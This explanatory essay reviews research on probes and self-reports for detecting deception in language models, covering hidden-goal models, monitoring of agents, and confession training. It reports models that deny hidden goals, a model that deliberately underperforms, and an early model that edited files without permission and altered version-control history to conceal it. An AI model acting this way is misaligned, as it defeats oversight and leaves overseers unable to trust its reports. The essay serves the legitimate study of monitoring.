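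The weakness of this design is that the answer key may persuade the model as well as pressure it, and a model that sincerely changed its mind would not be lying when it gave the new letter. The researchers partly addressed this with a follow-up question, which asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. If the model had switched, "yes" is false even if it now believes the new answer. The test is therefore better evidence that a probe can detect a false explanation of why the model gave an answer than that it can detect a false answer.

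Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often give false answers. All four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. A language model from another developer labelled the answers as truthful or deceptive, so the labels are more direct evidence that an answer was false than that the model believed it was false.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained, plus one of their own. Each model has a hidden goal that it denies. The probes had to separate these false denials from true denials of goals the model didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and 0.63 for a model that deliberately does badly at maths. Most of these results are much better than those of Cooney and colleagues.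 The larger, more varied training set and the use of several layers instead of one are plausible reasons. But AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and the threshold was part of the problem in the earlier study.

The researchers argue that the probe may have been right about the maths model, because the model doesn't necessarily believe in that context that it has the goal. This explanation is convenient after a failure, and it would make any probe hard to refute. But it has some independent support, because the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the researchers included an example of the bad maths in the conversation. The probe may also have failed because the model had access to the belief only through its written reasoning, which the researchers deleted before they ran the probe.

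### Asking the model about its last answer

Several of these detectors combine a self-monitoring test with a probe. They prompt the model with a question about its last answer, then use its activations or probabilities instead of its reply.

Suppose a model is asked whether its last response was truthful. After a lie, it gives "yes" a probability of 97 percent and "no" 3 percent. After an honest answer, it gives "yes" 99.9 percent and "no" 0.1 percent. It replies "yes" both times, but a researcher can tell the cases apart by comparing the probabilities. Hollinsworth and colleagues used this comparison as a baseline. On the eight models with hidden goals, a probe trained on some 153,000 transcripts did no better than the baseline, with a median AUROC of 0.908 compared with 0.913.

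The "did you lie?" probe in Cooney and colleagues' study reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no reply. Its training included both lies that the model then admitted and lies that it stood by, so it can't succeed just by detecting the word "yes". But when von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the same persona prompt, the probe tended to rank the true answer as the lie. Another of their tests conflicts with the defence that a flat-earther who calls the Earth round is lying in character. In that test, a persona privately held a false belief, and the probe still ranked true answers above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. Obedience is a better explanation, but it is incomplete, because on Gemma 4 31B the same probe passed the obedience test and still scored only 0.171 after the persona prompts.

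Even a perfect score on such a detector would show only that the researcher can catch the lies, not that the model does.

### Flagging cases for review

Suppose a company screens 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe that catches 90 percent of the deceptive ones and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the rest will flag 90 deceptive transcripts and 999 honest ones, so only about 8 percent of its flags are right. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent.

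Flags can still be useful when only 8 percent of the flagged transcripts are deceptive, if people review them. Reviewers would find 90 deceptive transcripts among the 1,089 flagged ones, compared with an expected one among 1,089 chosen at random. But no single flag justifies the claim that the model lied.

For this purpose, an evaluator doesn't need to establish what the model believes or whether it uses the state the probe reads. Cooney and colleagues describe a "weak hope" that detectors will contribute to a wider set of checks, even if they detect something that merely accompanies lying. Their "strong hope" is for confident claims about beliefs, for example that a model has at most a 5 percent chance of believing it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope well beyond current methods.

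Flagging requires a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, measured on transcripts like the ones to be screened, at a threshold the evaluator fixed in advance. An AUROC doesn't provide these rates. Small changes in how the threshold is set can greatly change the catch rate. An earlier study reported that a probe caught 96 percent of lies at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found an apparent discrepancy in how the study's code set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 percent. In the example above, the probe would miss about 27 deceptive transcripts instead of 4.

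The best results so far come from tests on AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden task alongside their main one. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the agent a question after each action and read its activations. On one set of scenarios, their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that monitored the agent's actions without seeing its reasoning. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, one type of probe flagged more of the largest Qwen agent's steps after the hidden task began than an outside language model did, by 25 to 28 percentage points. The researchers set the thresholds for flagging a step on the test data, so the false-alarm rate in deployment could be higher. On longer tasks, they also had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to avoid false alarms, which requires some idea of what to look for.

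If the probe flags nothing, an evaluator may conclude that the transcripts are unlikely to contain many lies of the kind used to validate the probe. If the probe catches 90 percent of such lies and its misses are independent, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing all three lies in a set of three. The misses may not be independent, because if a model lies repeatedly for the same reason, the probe could miss every lie.

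### Explaining a failure

To say that a model gave a false answer *because* it was lying, an evaluator needs evidence that the model believed the opposite at the time and that this belief affected what it wrote. A probe can help show the belief, but showing its effect requires an intervention. In Jayabahu's study, the probe read the flag perfectly, but adding its direction to the activations, at strengths up to 1.35 times the median size of an activation, made at most 2 of 1,000 false answers truthful.

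In a second Gemma model, which lied because of an instruction, steering with the less accurate truth probe's direction changed answers more. When the flag was 1, it moved the share of truthful answers to the rival between 16 and 93 percent, compared with 37 to 52 percent for the accurate probe's direction. Neither result shows how the model uses the truth, because adding the same amount on every trial could just push the model towards answering "1".

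When an intervention changes nothing, the evaluator can conclude that this edit, at this layer and strength, doesn't control the answer. The model may still use the information, for example through a second copy of it. In a Qwen model, an edit using the accurate probe's direction did raise the share of truthful answers to 57 percent, at a higher strength than any Jayabahu had tried on Gemma.

Developers already use internal evidence to explain misconduct by models. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 includes white-box analyses, which examine the model's internal activity. In a few cases during internal testing, early versions of the model did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. One edited files without permission and altered the version-control system so that the edits wouldn't appear in its history. According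 to the newsletter writer Huang, Anthropic reports that "features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation, and avoiding suspicion" were active alongside the relevant reasoning.

"Associated with" is the right wording for this evidence, because a feature's name describes the material that tends to activate it. hugobowne's *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of these methods, lists names such as "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and such a feature could activate while a model summarises a novel about a guilty character. According to the same summary, Anthropic found the features that matter by using gradient attributions, which estimate how much a small change in a feature would affect the output. This is some evidence that the model uses those features, but weaker evidence than changing a feature and observing the result would give.

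A companion page, hugobowne's *Section 4a*, describes the findings as "internal representations of rule violation, concealment, and strategic manipulation". This description adds nothing if "representation" is used loosely, but in the strict sense it makes the much stronger claim that the model had states with the content that it was breaking a rule. To support that claim, an evaluator could show that the prompt stated the rule, then check whether suppressing the feature stops the model from hiding what it did. In the file-editing case, the altered history is better evidence of concealment than the feature.

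### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Predictions from a probe depend on it working the same way across conditions, so the evidence has to come from conditions that differ from its training. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and tested them on ten deception datasets. The probe trained on the standard pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. On one dataset, in which models are pressured to contradict facts they know, it scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. A probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697 on the same dataset.

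Choosing the best probe for each dataset gave an average of 0.797, compared with 0.721 for the best single probe. The researchers picked these probes after seeing the test results, so 0.797 is an upper bound. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that matching probes to datasets can also work in advance. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and choose probes to match. This is sensible advice for flagging known problems, but it helps less in predicting whether a model will deceive in a way nobody has thought of.

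When an evaluator compares a model across conditions, a change in the probe can look like a change in the model. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. A single probe, fitted on a reference version and left unchanged, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them. Probes refitted for each version ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, so their low scores would not by themselves show that some wordings had stopped the model from representing the truth. An unchanged probe can also do worse than refitted ones. On the version of the game where the model had to work out the flag's value, an unchanged probe scored 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

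A model's beliefs about itself may also depend on the role it is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their own model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. When the prompt identified the user as a business customer, the probe flagged 94 percent of the false denials, with a 2 percent false-alarm rate. When the prompt identified the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2 percent of the same denials. The researchers suggest that in this role the model "believes" it has no hidden goal. An evaluator who found nothing while testing as a free customer could therefore draw a conclusion about how the model behaves with free customers, but not with business customers.

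Anthropic revised such a prediction in its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low" and attributes the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which showed how models had behaved in unexpected circumstances.

### Relying on the model to report its own errors

A probe that detects errors doesn't help a user who sees only the model's replies, unless another system acts on the probe's output. To rely on a model's own reports, an evaluator needs to know how often the model reports naturally occurring errors and how often it reports errors it didn't make, given the same request.

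The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that OpenAI trained to answer the user and then write a "Confession Report" on whether it followed its instructions. OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty and scores it separately from the answer, so a model that cheated can still earn a reward by admitting it. The blogger Mitra reports that the model confesses to bad behaviour about 74 percent of the time on average.

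Some models also confess falsely. Cooney and colleagues put 22 questions about hidden goals and training to the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, and it falsely confessed on four of them, for example by agreeing that it had a hidden objective. It also falsely admitted to four bad habits, such as making up citations, on 17.5 to 20 percent of the questions about each, compared with at most 2.5 percent for two Qwen models. A confession from a model like this one may be weak evidence about its goals.

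The absence of a confession is evidence that the model followed the rules only to the extent that it would have confessed to breaking them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers break a rule, and the model confesses to 74 of them and never confesses falsely. Of the 926 answers without a confession, 26 break a rule, so the absence of a confession lowers the chance of a violation from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. This calculation assumes that the 74 percent rate applies to every kind of violation. Mitra notes that confessions fail when the model doesn't know that it did something wrong, as with genuine mistakes and confident inventions. For those errors, the absence of a confession is hardly evidence. A lie detector would miss them too, because the model believes what it says, so an evaluator would need a probe for the error itself or a check against the facts.
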